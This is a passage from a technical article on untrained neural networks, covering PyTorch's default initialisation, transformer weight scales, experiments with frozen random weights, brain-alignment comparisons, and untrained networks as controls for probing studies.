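PyTorch's default shows how much this can matter. When a program creates a linear or convolutional layer without choosing an initialisation, the source code of PyTorch fills the weights by calling its Kaiming function with *a* = √5. The parameter *a* is the slope of a leaky ReLU for negative inputs, and a slope of 2.24 would amplify negative values more than positive ones, which no ordinary rectifier does. The function draws weights uniformly between −*B* and *B*, where

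$$B = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+a^2}}\,\sqrt{\frac{3}{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\,\sqrt{\frac{3}{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

A uniform distribution on this range has variance $B^2/3$, so the weights have variance $1/(3n)$, a sixth of what the He rule prescribes. The biases come from the same range. PyTorch 2.13's documentation for *Conv2d* still gives this range for both weights and biases.

PyTorch's odd slope of √5 is left over from rewriting older code. In a forum thread called *Why the default negative_slope for kaiming_uniform initialization of Convolution and Linear layers*, one answer explains that the developers expressed their existing default through the newer function, and advises against reading √5 as a recommendation. Another thread, *nn.Linear default weight initialisation assumes leaky relu activation*, traces the default to the 1998 advice of LeCun and colleagues, but they recommended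 a variance of 1/*n*, three times larger than PyTorch's. PyTorch uses the same range that Glorot and Bengio criticised in 2010 for shrinking signals.

In a stack of ReLU layers, each with 256 inputs and 256 units, the default weights multiply the mean square of each layer's inputs by 256 × 1/768 = 1/3. The ReLU then halves it, so the input's contribution falls to a sixth at each layer. The biases add 1/1,536 each time. If the original inputs have a mean square of 1, their contribution after ten layers is 1/60,466,176, while the accumulated biases contribute about 1/1,280. The last two columns of the table are for a pair of perpendicular inputs and use the wide-layer formulas.

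| Layers | Mean square, default | Share from the input | Angle between inputs, default | Angle between inputs, He rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.167 | 99.6% | 71° | 71° |
| 2 | 0.029 | 97% | 60° | 60° |
| 5 | 0.00091 | 14% | 17° | 43° |
| 10 | 0.00078 | 0.002% | 0.2° | 29° |

Up to the second layer, the default is almost as good as the He rule because the signal is still much larger than the biases. By the tenth layer, the two activation vectors differ by only 0.4% of their length. The bfloat16 format, common in language models, spaces neighbouring numbers 0.4% to 0.8% apart, so rounding alone would obscure most of the difference.

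The biases cause all of the extra loss. Without them, the default weights would give the same angles as the He rule. Using the He rule for the weights and keeping the default biases also works, because the biases from ten layers then add less than 1% to the mean square.

In exact arithmetic, a probe could still recover much of the information about the input. The biases of a given network are fixed, so they give each unit a constant offset that the probe can subtract. In the late layers, almost every unit is either active for all inputs or inactive for all inputs, so the remaining differences between inputs pass through nearly linearly. But these differences are about 5,000 times smaller than under the He rule. To use them, the probe needs weights about 5,000 times larger, which makes a squared penalty on those weights about 25 million times larger. Someone who trains a penalised probe on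 raw activations could easily conclude that the tenth layer of a default network contains no information about the input.

### Residual connections and normalisation

Modern networks rarely rely on the weights alone to control the size of the signal. In a residual network, the input can reach the output along a path that has no weights to shrink it. The size of the weights determines how large a change each block adds to its input.

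Take residual blocks in which the change is a ReLU layer followed by random weights, without biases. If the change is α times as large as the block's input, the cosine similarity becomes

$$c' = \frac{c + \alpha^2 f(c)}{1+\alpha^2}.$$

Ten blocks reduce the angle between perpendicular inputs from 90 degrees to 45 when α = 1, but only to 88 when α = 0.1. Smaller weights preserve more of the geometry here because they bring each block closer to copying its input, whereas in the default PyTorch stack they let the biases dominate.

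Normalisation layers remove scale directly. Because batch normalisation recentres and rescales each unit over a batch of inputs, it cancels both the size of the preceding weights and any bias added just before it. The PyTorch default is therefore fairly harmless in networks that normalise after every layer. Layer normalisation works on one input at a time, subtracting the mean over all the units in a layer and dividing by their standard deviation. RMS normalisation skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both give the same output for an activation vector and for any positive multiple of it. (The exception is a very faint signal, because the formulas include a small constant to prevent division by zero.)

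Normalising a signal does not necessarily preserve the angles between inputs. RMS normalisation preserves them wherever it is placed. Layer normalisation hardly changes them when applied to a wide layer's pre-activations, whose mean over units is already close to zero. When applied after the ReLU, it subtracts the positive mean that all inputs share. Two inputs then follow the map *g* of the shifted ReLU, under which near-duplicates drift apart. Moving layer normalisation from before the ReLU to after it can therefore take a random network from the edge of chaos into the chaotic phase.

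### How transformers start out

Transformers combine residual connections with normalisation. Each position in a text has an activation vector that starts as its token's embedding, a learned list of numbers. Attention blocks then add information from other positions, and feed-forward blocks add the output of a small two-layer network applied to each position separately. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream.

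The initial weights of language models usually follow simpler recipes than the He rule. According to *Weight Initialization*, a set of notes on rebuilding GPT-2, that model's weight matrices and embeddings start with a standard deviation of 0.02, and its biases start at zero. For matrices that write into the residual stream, the standard deviation is divided by $\sqrt{2L}$, where *L* is the number of layers, because each layer adds to the stream twice. In the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and a width of 768, this gives those matrices a standard deviation of 0.0041. The He rule would give 0.051 for matrices with 768 inputs.

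A rough value for the initial weight scale is good enough partly because networks can still train well when it is somewhat off. Han (2025), in *Weight Initialization and Variance Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, varied the starting standard deviation of the weights in small ReLU networks and found stable learning for values from about 0.01 to 0.1.

According to the GPT-2 notes, the depth-scaled matrices keep the variance of the residual stream roughly constant with depth. This is true when comparing networks of different depths, because the variance of each addition is divided by the number of additions. Within one network the stream still grows considerably. In the smallest GPT-2, the token and position embeddings together start it at a variance of 0.0008. GELU, the smooth activation function in the feed-forward blocks, gives hidden activations with a mean square of about 0.106, and a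 block with 3,072 hidden units then adds

$$3072 \times 0.106 \times 0.0041^2 \approx 0.0054.$$

The first feed-forward block therefore adds nearly seven times the variance of the embeddings. After 12 such blocks, ignoring attention, the embeddings account for only about 1% of the total variance. The final activations of an untrained GPT-2 still depend on the token, but a probe there mostly receives the output of random nonlinear layers rather than a copy of the embedding.

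The Pythia language models, built for studying training, use a different scheme taken from earlier open models (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Pythia*, 2023). *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) gives the formulas. In a model with width *d* and *L* layers, the feed-forward output matrices have a standard deviation of $2/(L\sqrt{d})$, and the other matrices have $\sqrt{2/(d+4d)}$. The second value is the Xavier compromise for a matrix with *d* inputs and 4*d* outputs, but it is used for matrices of other shapes too.

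| Pythia model | Width | Layers | Most weights | Feed-forward output weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 million parameters | 512 | 6 | 0.028 | 0.015 |
| 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 24 | 0.014 | 0.0018 |
| 12 billion | 5,120 | 36 | 0.0088 | 0.00078 |

Newer designs depart further from the assumptions behind the He rule. The models in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) use RMS normalisation before each block and an activation function called SwiGLU, which passes one weighted sum through the Swish function and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. When signals are small, doubling the weights in both sums makes the product about four times larger, whereas a ReLU's output would only double. A rule derived for ReLUs therefore cannot give the right size for these weights.

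### When all the tokens look alike

An untrained transformer can lose the differences between positions in a text as well as the differences between texts. For each position, attention scores the others by taking the dot product of two weighted versions of the activation vectors, then turns the scores into shares that add up to one. In the smallest GPT-2, the starting weights give scores with a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the shares are nearly equal. Doubling the weights would quadruple the scores and make attention noticeably selective.

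If every position attended equally to the whole text, an attention block would output the same vector at every position. Without residual connections, all positions would be identical after one block. With somewhat unequal attention, they take longer to converge, but their differences still shrink doubly exponentially with depth. Residual connections prevent this loss because adding the same vector to every position leaves the differences between them unchanged, and only the shared part of their activations grows.

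Normalisation and the size of the output weights affect how quickly the shared part grows. The following figures are for a simplified transformer with only attention blocks, where attention is spread equally over 100 positions and the token vectors start perpendicular to each other. The random weights in each block preserve the size of the average passing through them, except for the scaling in the last row.

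| Arrangement | Cosine similarity of two tokens after 12 layers | After 48 layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residual connections, no normalisation | 0.976 | Above 0.999999 |
| Normalisation at the start of each block | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| The same, with output weights divided by √*L* | 0.016 | 0.017 |

Without normalisation, each block adds a vector whose size is proportional to the stream's, so the shared part's mean square eventually doubles at every layer. Normalising the block's input limits the size of each addition, so the shared part grows steadily instead of exponentially. Dividing the output weights by √*L* limits the total added over all layers, and the tokens stay almost perpendicular at either depth. Feed-forward blocks also make tokens more similar because GELU activations have a positive mean, so similarities would be higher in a full model.

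The same distinction between steady and exponential growth appears in the gradients. Some recent transformers replace layer normalisation with a fixed tanh-like function of each activation, which is simpler to compute. *Normalization-free transformers are subcritical*, a blog post, compares their gradients at initialisation with those of residual networks that normalise each block's input. Going back from the last layer, gradients grow as a power of depth with normalisation but much faster, as a stretched exponential, with the tanh-like functions, so training may need more careful tuning. The theory here is less complete than for plain ReLU stacks. Fernandez Sarmiento's equations also describe wide plain networks, and a dropout schedule based on them brought smaller gains in transformers than in the networks it was derived for.

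### Many distributions called "untrained"

Two researchers who both test an "untrained" network of the same design may be using weights generated by different schemes. Pythia is a documented example. Biderman and colleagues saved every Pythia model at initialisation, so anyone can download the exact random weights from which training began. But a new model built from Pythia's configuration file with the Hugging Face software library gets its weights from that library's own scheme. In *Model init does not correspond to paper's (and pre-trained weights') initialization scheme*, the user jacobpfau reported that the saved version of the 70-million-parameter model performed far better on the user's own data than the newly built one. The post gives no figures.

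The configuration file for that model sets a standard deviation of 0.02, while the developers' scheme used 0.028 and 0.015. At 12 billion parameters, 0.02 would make the feed-forward output weights about 26 times too large. Each feed-forward block would then add far more to the residual stream than in the network that Biderman and colleagues trained, and the token embeddings would make up a much smaller share of the stream.

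Researchers can re-randomise a trained network by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix or by drawing new weights from the original initialisation distribution. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the trained weights, which training has usually changed, while redrawing returns them to their initial scale. Researchers must also decide whether to randomise the embeddings and the normalisation layers' parameters, which matters for experiments with sparse autoencoders. A random network's score depends on the distribution that produced its weights and biases. Without knowing that distribution, readers cannot tell whether a low score comes from the lack of training or from, say, PyTorch's default biases.

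## What can be done with untrained features

Researchers can test how useful untrained features are by freezing most of a network's random weights and training only a small part. If the network performs well, this may be because the data is easy to classify even from the raw input, because the architecture (the arrangement of operations such as convolution and pooling) produces useful features whatever the weights are, or because the trained part has learned most of what the task requires.

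Each explanation needs its own comparison. Training a classifier on the raw input shows how much performance is possible from the data alone. Changing the architecture while keeping the weights random shows what the architecture adds, and limiting which part of the network is trained shows how much performance depends on learning.

### Random filters on small sets of pictures

In 2009, Jarrett and colleagues tested random filters on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of objects in 101 categories. A filter is the set of weights that a convolutional layer applies at every position. Each stage of the network applied random filters and a tanh function, took absolute values, normalised the contrast in each neighbourhood and pooled nearby activations by averaging them. Jarrett and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on the output, using 30 pictures per category. For comparison, they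 also trained the filters. The lecture slides *Computer vision* reproduce their results.

| Network | Accuracy, random filters | Accuracy, trained filters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One stage, complete | 53.3% | 54.8% |
| Two stages, complete | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| Two stages, no contrast normalisation | 33.7% | 59.5% |
| Two stages, no absolute values | 19.6% | 31.0% |
| Two stages, neither | 8.8% | 29.7% |

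Guessing would be right about 1% of the time. The random-filter column shows how much the architecture contributes, because only the operations around the filters change. These operations raise the two-stage network's accuracy from 9% to 63%, while training the filters of the complete network adds less than two percentage points. Taking absolute values matters because a random filter gives positive and negative responses at neighbouring positions, and averaging these cancels most of the signal.

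The learned part of the two-stage network, its classifier, had about 418,000 weights, connecting 4,096 features to 102 outputs (one for background). Caltech-101 is a favourable case for random filters because it has so few labelled pictures. On NORB, a set of photographs of toys in five categories, random filters did about as well as trained ones when labels were scarce. As the number of labelled pictures rose to 4,860 per category, the trained network's error fell to 5.6%, while the error with random filters stayed high.

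Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, explained part of this success mathematically. They studied a unit that applies one filter *f* across a region *x* of the picture, squares the responses and adds them up. If the filter wraps around at the edges, the unit's activation is, up to a constant,

$$p(x) = \sum_{\omega} |F(\omega)|^2\,|X(\omega)|^2,$$

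where *F* and *X* are the strengths of each spatial frequency ω in the filter and the picture. For a picture of fixed total strength, the sum is largest when the picture contains only the filter's strongest frequency, which makes it a pattern of regular stripes. Moving the stripes changes their phase but not |*X*|, so the activation stays the same. A random filter also has a strongest frequency. The unit therefore detects stripes of one width and orientation wherever they appear, without any training. For ordinary filters that stop at the edges, stripes are still nearly optimal, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the region's width.

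Saxe and colleagues tested this explanation by using a different random filter at every position, which removes the convolution. Across 11 architectures, accuracy fell by an average of 3.8 percentage points on a version of NORB and 1.5 on greyscale CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. On greyscale CIFAR-10, a linear classifier got 28.2% from raw pixels, 53.2% from the best random network and 59.5% from the best trained one. Convolution therefore explains only a little of the random network's 25-point gain over raw pixels. Most of the gain must come from what both versions share. One candidate is squaring, which gives the classifier products of pixel values that it could not get from a weighted sum of pixels.

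Many trained networks did worse than networks with random weights but better filter and pooling sizes. Architectures that scored well with random weights also tended to score well after training, so Saxe and colleagues used random weights to search quickly for good designs. For a two-layer network on CIFAR-10, this search raised the accuracy after training from 70.6% to 73.1%.

On the full NORB set, a random network reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 96.1% for a similar trained network and 94.4% for Jarrett and colleagues' trained network. The random network had 48 feature maps, while the similar trained network had 16, and the extra random features may have made up for some of the missing training.

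### Random layers in a deeper network

Random filters did much worse in an eight-layer network modelled on AlexNet. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues froze the first few layers at random weights and trained the rest on ImageNet. Accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers and was near chance with three or more.

Freezing alone cannot explain such a large drop. Yosinski and colleagues copied the first layers from a trained network, froze them and trained new layers above them on the same pictures. Accuracy didn't change when they froze one or two layers. It fell somewhat when they froze up to the middle of the network, because the new layers could not relearn how the original layers had worked together.

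Near-chance accuracy is still weak evidence that the random layers had lost the information. With three random layers, the training error failed to converge, so the layers above had learned practically nothing. Training the same architecture sometimes stalled even when every layer could learn. In a test with smaller training sets, the fully trainable network reached 0.4% accuracy with one or two pictures per category, only 0.1% (chance) with 5 to 100, and 38% with 250. Yosinski and colleagues call their result with random layers one new data point and suggest that different layer sizes or initialisation details might help considerably.

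Yosinski and colleagues also suggest that the trained networks on Caltech-101 were overfitting, which would make random filters look better by comparison. The NORB results fit this explanation. Neither set of experiments gives a general limit on how many layers of a classifier can be left random before its accuracy suffers, because the two sets differed in depth, activation function and dataset all at once.

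### Choosing a subnetwork

One can also leave every weight at its random value and learn only which connections to keep. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, did this with a method called edge-popup. Each connection has a frozen weight *w* and an adjustable score *s*. The network uses only the highest-scoring connections in each layer, for example the top 30%, and treats the others as zero.

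Gradient descent adjusts the scores. For a connection from unit *u* to unit *v*, the update is

$$s_{uv} \leftarrow s_{uv} - \alpha \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y_v} \, w_{uv} x_u,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the error, $x_u$ the first unit's activation, $y_v$ the second unit's pre-activation and α the learning rate. The score rises when the connection's contribution $w_{uv}x_u$ would push the pre-activation in the direction that lowers the error. Unused connections also receive updates, so they can enter the subnetwork later.

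The best result came from Wide ResNet-50, a residual network with 69 million weights. Ramanujan and colleagues set each weight to $+\sqrt{2/n}$ or $-\sqrt{2/n}$ at random, which gives exactly the He variance. A subnetwork with 20.6 million of these weights classified 73.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly. This matches the accuracy of a fully trained ResNet-34 of about the same size, though training all of Wide ResNet-50's weights gives 78.1%. With Gaussian weights drawn by the ordinary He rule, a subnetwork reached 67.95%.

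Choosing the subnetwork is a form of learning, even though no weight changes. The search adjusts 69 million scores over 100 passes through labelled pictures. Specifying which 30% of the connections to keep takes up to about 61 million bits, while the labels of all 1.28 million training pictures contain at most 13 million bits. With every connection kept, the network's guesses are random, so nearly all the information about the task must come from the selection.

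There is also a mathematical reason to expect good subnetworks. A sufficiently wide random network almost certainly contains a subnetwork with weights close to those of any given smaller trained network. But finding it requires knowing what to look for, as it would to find a particular sentence in a very long string of random letters. The experiment shows that useful subnetworks can be found among random weights, not that an untrained network already recognises objects.

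### Training only a transformer's embeddings

The learned part can also come before the random layers. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained a transformer's token and position embeddings and its unembedding, the final matrix that turns activations into scores for each possible next token. They froze everything in between. Their main tests used two-layer networks 1,024 units wide, with about 25 million frozen parameters.

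| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Only the unembedding trained, width 1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding two numbers modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Recalling the value paired with a marker earlier in the text | 100% | 7.5% | 17.7% |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 27.3% |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% |

For the parentheses task, the trained part had only about 90,000 parameters. The setup in the last column is the closest to an ordinary probe, because the input encoding stays random and only a linear reader at the end is trained. On modular addition, this reader got 48% of its training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones, so the perfect score depended on learning the input encoding.

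Learned embeddings can change what the frozen layers do. With arbitrary activation vectors, attention scores at this width have a standard deviation of only about 0.4, so attention is nearly uniform. But a random matrix amplifies some combinations of inputs much more than others. If the embeddings line up with the strongly amplified combinations, scores can reach about 50 in a head with 64 units, which is enough to select a single position. Zhong and Andreas observed this kind of selective attention in the recall task, where one head linked each value to its marker and a head in the next layer linked the final marker to the matching value, much as in fully trained models.

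"Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers" describes training only the embedding and output layers as selecting a low-dimensional subspace on which the random layers already perform the right computation. This works when the task needs few dimensions. When a random transformer of width 512 was trained this way to imitate small transformers, the error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 16 and then 32.

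Random layers were also poor at storing arbitrary facts. When transformers 128 units wide had to memorise 262,144 random associations, the fully trained one got 81% right and the one with random layers got 4.5%. Having fewer trainable parameters explains only part of this gap, because the random transformer also stored less in each one (0.41 bits, compared with 2.88 for the fully trained transformer).

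On a set of simple children's stories, a random transformer 512 units wide wrote mostly grammatical but rather incoherent text. Its loss was 2.64, equivalent to choosing among about 14 equally likely tokens, compared with 1.35, or about four tokens, for full training. A fully trained transformer only 32 units wide did about as well as the random one.

A prompt can replace the trained embeddings. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make an entirely random transformer reproduce a kernel estimator, which predicts a value by averaging known examples, with nearby ones counting more. The transformer's weights don't change, but the prompt has to supply the information about the function being approximated.

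### Rebuilding pictures from a random code

An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses a picture into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the picture from it. In *Decoding Projections From Frozen Random Weights in Autoencoders*, Thomas, Ramani and colleagues (2025) froze the encoder at random weights and decoded pictures from its output. They used three datasets, six code lengths and 28 initialisation configurations. The random codes captured "broad structural themes" of the pictures. Thomas and colleagues recommend random encoders as baselines.

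A recognisable reconstruction combines information from the code with what the decoder has learned about pictures in general. Suppose a set of pictures varies along only 50 linearly independent directions. A random linear encoder with 50 outputs then keeps everything that distinguishes them, and a trained linear decoder can rebuild them exactly, however many pixels they have. The decoder learns those 50 directions from the training pictures, while the encoder's weights are set without using them. To separate the two contributions, one could retrain the decoder on codes shuffled among the pictures. It could still learn what a typical picture looks like, but the codes would no longer identify individual pictures.

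### Untrained networks as models of the brain

Neuroscientists compare networks with brain recordings to find out which models resemble the brain's visual processing. In *Can visual object representations in the human brain be modelled by untrained convolutional neural networks with random weights?*, Truzzi and Cusack (2020) found that the representations in an untrained AlexNet reflected those in the brain. Later work tried to determine how much of such matches is due to the architecture.

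According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner compared dozens of wide, untrained networks with recordings from humans and monkeys. Convolutional networks with particular changes in dimensionality performed nearly as well as classic trained models.

Researchers usually measure the match between a network and the brain in one of two ways. Regression trains a linear map from the network's activations to the responses of each voxel, a small block of brain tissue in a scan. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how much the network's activations differ between each pair of pictures, does the same for the brain's responses, and compares the two sets of differences. RSA needs no trained map, but its result can depend heavily on how researchers normalise the data.

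*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare small convolutional networks with human responses in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. The untrained network scored 0.030 higher than the trained one. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention* (2026), by the same author, later traced this advantage to average responses that all the pictures shared. Subtracting the scanning session's average pattern from the brain data reduced the advantage to 0.005.

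The untrained network had an advantage because the RSA measure didn't remove the average response of each ReLU unit and voxel over the set of pictures. ReLU units have different positive averages, and voxels' averages also differ, so the comparison depended mostly on how strongly each picture drove the overall response. In V1, this strength follows the picture's contrast. In a second dataset with eight people, the untrained network had no advantage under the standard normalisation, but led by 0.116 when Leutenegger left these averages in. Removing the effect of response strength turned this lead into a deficit of 0.009.

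With regression, the trained network predicted voxel responses better than the untrained one throughout. In the first dataset, with the most detailed features, its predictions had a median correlation of 0.088 with the responses, against about 0.043 for the untrained network. A baseline that used only brightness and local contrast, which tests for structure already in the data, reached 0.111, higher than either network. Both networks were small, and training used only CIFAR-10, so the result does not rule out a larger benefit from architecture or training in other models.

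Training matters more clearly for object recognition. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared the features that different networks have in common. Untrained networks shared some structure, but it differed strongly from the structure that trained networks shared. It was also significantly worse at explaining human similarity judgements and activity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a higher visual area.

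Studies of language have found broadly similar results. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) summarises earlier work showing that untrained models had some similarity to brain responses and that training increased this similarity. In *Topoformer* (2025), the match between an untrained variant of the language model BERT and the brain's language network varied widely between people and was not statistically significant.

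An untrained network can match brain responses better if researchers use the brain data to choose its architecture. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* describes an evolutionary search for convolutional architectures that match these responses. With random weights, the resulting networks scored higher than trained image classifiers. As with edge-popup, the selection is a form of learning even though the weights are untrained.

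### The size of the frozen weights

Most of these experiments did not test different weight sizes. Saxe and colleagues found that uniform, Laplacian and Gaussian weights worked equally well if they were centred on zero. Their networks should also be insensitive to weight size, because multiplying a filter by *k* multiplies its squared responses by *k*², and Saxe and colleagues tuned the classifier's penalty separately.

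Small random weights may have contributed to Yosinski and colleagues' poor results. If their random layers kept AlexNet's standard deviation of 0.01, the signal after three of them would be about 90 times smaller than under the He rule. The signal would keep its information, apart from the effect of any biases, but the trained layers above would start with a much weaker input.

The random transformers probably depend on the scale of their weights too. Zhong and Andreas always used GPT-2's starting values for the frozen layers. Attention scores grow with the square of the weight size, so weights one tenth as large would reduce the highest attainable score from about 50 to about 0.5. Attention could then no longer select a single position, and larger embeddings would not help because layer normalisation fixes the size of the input to attention.

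Only Ramanujan and colleagues report a clear effect of weight size. On CIFAR-10, their method did far worse with Xavier weights, probably because the smaller weights made good subnetworks harder to find. Equally good subnetworks still exist, since rescaling the weights of a ReLU network without biases doesn't change which class it predicts. But in the deepest network they tried on CIFAR-10, which had 11 layers, the outputs would be 45 times smaller, and this changes the error and the gradients that guide the search.

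Keeping only a fraction *k* of the connections also reduces the signal. Multiplying the remaining weights by $\sqrt{1/k}$ compensates for this, which clearly helped on ImageNet but made no visible difference on CIFAR-10. The shape of the weight distribution also mattered, as the signed constants did better than Gaussian weights with the same variance. One likely reason is that many Gaussian weights are close to zero, so those connections contribute little.

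## Untrained networks as a control for probes

Alain and Bengio's digit probes did well before the network was trained, so a high score on a trained network may depend little on what the network learned. The property being probed may be easy to read from the input, or the probe may have learned the task from its own labelled examples. A comparison with an untrained network of the same design shows how much of the score these explanations could account for. Two studies of language networks made this comparison in 2018, and the untrained networks did surprisingly well in both.

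### Untrained sentence encoders

In *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) studied sentence encoders, networks that turn a whole sentence into one vector. They probed these vectors for ten properties, using a small nonlinear network as the probe and 100,000 labelled sentences per property. One of their encoders was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence word by word in both directions and updates its activations at each word. The sentence vector contains each unit's highest activation across the words.

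They left one copy of this encoder untrained and trained others on tasks such as translation and inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither). The table gives the probes' accuracy on six of the ten properties.

| Property | Guessing | Averaged word vectors | Untrained encoder | Trained on inference | Trained on translation into German |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
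| Sentence length, in six ranges | 20.0% | 66.6% | 73.3% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| Which of 1,000 words is present | 0.5% | 91.6% | 88.8% | 87.3% | 56.0% |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0% | 89.1% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.5% |
| Whether two neighbouring words are swapped | 50.0% | 50.8% | 70.6% | 65.1% | 72.1% |
| Whether two clauses are swapped | 50.0% | 54.8% | 68.3% | 66.8% | 76.2% |
| Whether a noun or verb is out of place | 50.0% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 62.1% | 73.4% |

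The untrained encoder beat the inference encoder on all ten properties, even though the inference encoder had been trained on about a million sentence pairs. The translation encoder beat the untrained one on nine properties but was much worse at identifying words.

Only the encoder was untrained. Its inputs were word vectors, lists of 300 numbers per word that came from earlier training on text, and averaging these vectors was enough to predict the main verb's tense 89% of the time. Most verbs in a sentence share a tense, and the main verb had the sentence's most common tense in 95.2% of the test sentences, so a probe can do well without knowing which verb is the main one. Averaging loses the order of the words, so a probe can't use the average to detect that two neighbouring words have been swapped. The random LSTM keeps some of this order because its activations at each word depend on the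 words before and after it.

Random weights helped in some architectures but not others. An untrained convolutional encoder identified the right word only 17% of the time, far less often than the averaged word vectors did.

The 73% in the last row of the table is hard to explain, because a random network has no obvious way to detect which nouns and verbs fit a sentence. Conneau and colleagues suggested that some unknown bias of the architecture was responsible. But *No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) reports only 49.7% for a random bidirectional LSTM on the same task, no better than guessing. Wieting and Kiela also found that published scores for a similar encoder had depended on how the program handled padding, the filler symbols that make sentences equally long. A similar technical detail may account for the 73%.

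Wieting and Kiela's main experiment asked how much trained sentence encoders gain over random ones on ten practical tasks, such as judging whether a film review is favourable. They kept the trained word vectors, combined them in three random ways and trained only a linear classifier on the result. The best random encoder for each task was on average 1.7 points behind InferSent, an encoder trained on inference. It was 0.4 points ahead of SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train. (SkipThought used older word vectors, so that comparison isn't quite fair.)

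Part of the apparent benefit of training came from the length of the vectors. On a task of sorting questions by type, averaged 300-dimensional word vectors scored 81.5%, and InferSent, with 4,096 dimensions, scored 90.8%. A random projection of the word vectors to 4,096 dimensions scored 88.8%, so only two of InferSent's nine extra points can be attributed to training. Wieting and Kiela therefore recommend a random baseline with as many dimensions as the trained network.

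Wieting and Kiela's strongest random encoder was usually an echo state network, a recurrent network whose random weights are scaled so that the influence of earlier words fades. It beat the random LSTM on nine of the ten practical tasks. They think this was mainly because it had more settings to tune, including the size of the recurrent weights. The strength of an untrained baseline can therefore depend on how much effort goes into choosing its random weights.

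In tests for Conneau and colleagues' ten properties, the trained encoders beat the random ones mainly where word order mattered. SkipThought scored 69.4% at detecting swapped neighbouring words, compared with 62.9% for the best random encoder. The best random encoder scored 97.1% at identifying which word was present, compared with 93.5% for InferSent.

### When the probe has less data

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) tested an untrained LSTM with random word vectors as well as random weights, drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. The probe therefore could not rely on trained word vectors. It was a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and it had to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags, or its supertag from 1,327. A supertag describes how a word can combine with its neighbours, so predicting it requires more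 knowledge of the sentence's structure.

They also trained the probe on different amounts of the labelled data, which has about 50,000 sentences in total. The table compares the untrained LSTM with the best of the trained LSTMs, a language model that reads in both directions. The simple rule gives each word its most common tag in the probe's training data.

| Task and share of probe data | Simple rule | Untrained LSTM | Best trained LSTM |
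| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech, 100% | 89.9% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
| Supertag, 100% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.1% |
| Supertag, 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
| Supertag, 1% | 62.3% | 62.0% | 83.9% |

With all the data, the untrained network was only three points behind the best trained network on parts of speech. It beat some trained networks, including an autoencoder trained to reproduce 63 million sentences, which scored 91.8%. With 1% of the data, the untrained network was 20 points behind the best trained network and did worse than the simple rule.

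Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe on the untrained network was memorising the tags of common word combinations. Given enough examples, it could do this if the activations identified the current word and its neighbours. They tested this by training probes to identify a word a few positions away. Every trained LSTM did worse on this task than the untrained ones. The trained networks must therefore be better at tagging because their activations make grammatical categories easier to read, not because they preserve the words better.

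Probes predicted parts of speech more accurately from the untrained LSTM's first layer (93.7%) than from its second (90.5%). Earlier work had found the same pattern in trained translation networks. The architecture alone may be enough to produce it, so the pattern may not mean that training places this information in the first layer.

### Control tasks with random labels

Another control keeps the trained network but changes the labels, which tests how much the probe can do by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every distinct word a random part-of-speech tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. For example, "cat" might always be tagged as a verb and "dog" as a preposition. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity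 as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

They tested ELMo, a language model with two bidirectional LSTM layers. On its first layer, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%. The hidden layer hardly improved accuracy on the real tags but made the probe much better at memorising random ones. Cutting it to 10 units lowered accuracy on the random tags to 80.6% and left accuracy on the real tags almost unchanged, at 97.2%. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

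They then compared ELMo with an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's trained word vectors. These are the results for the linear probe:

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

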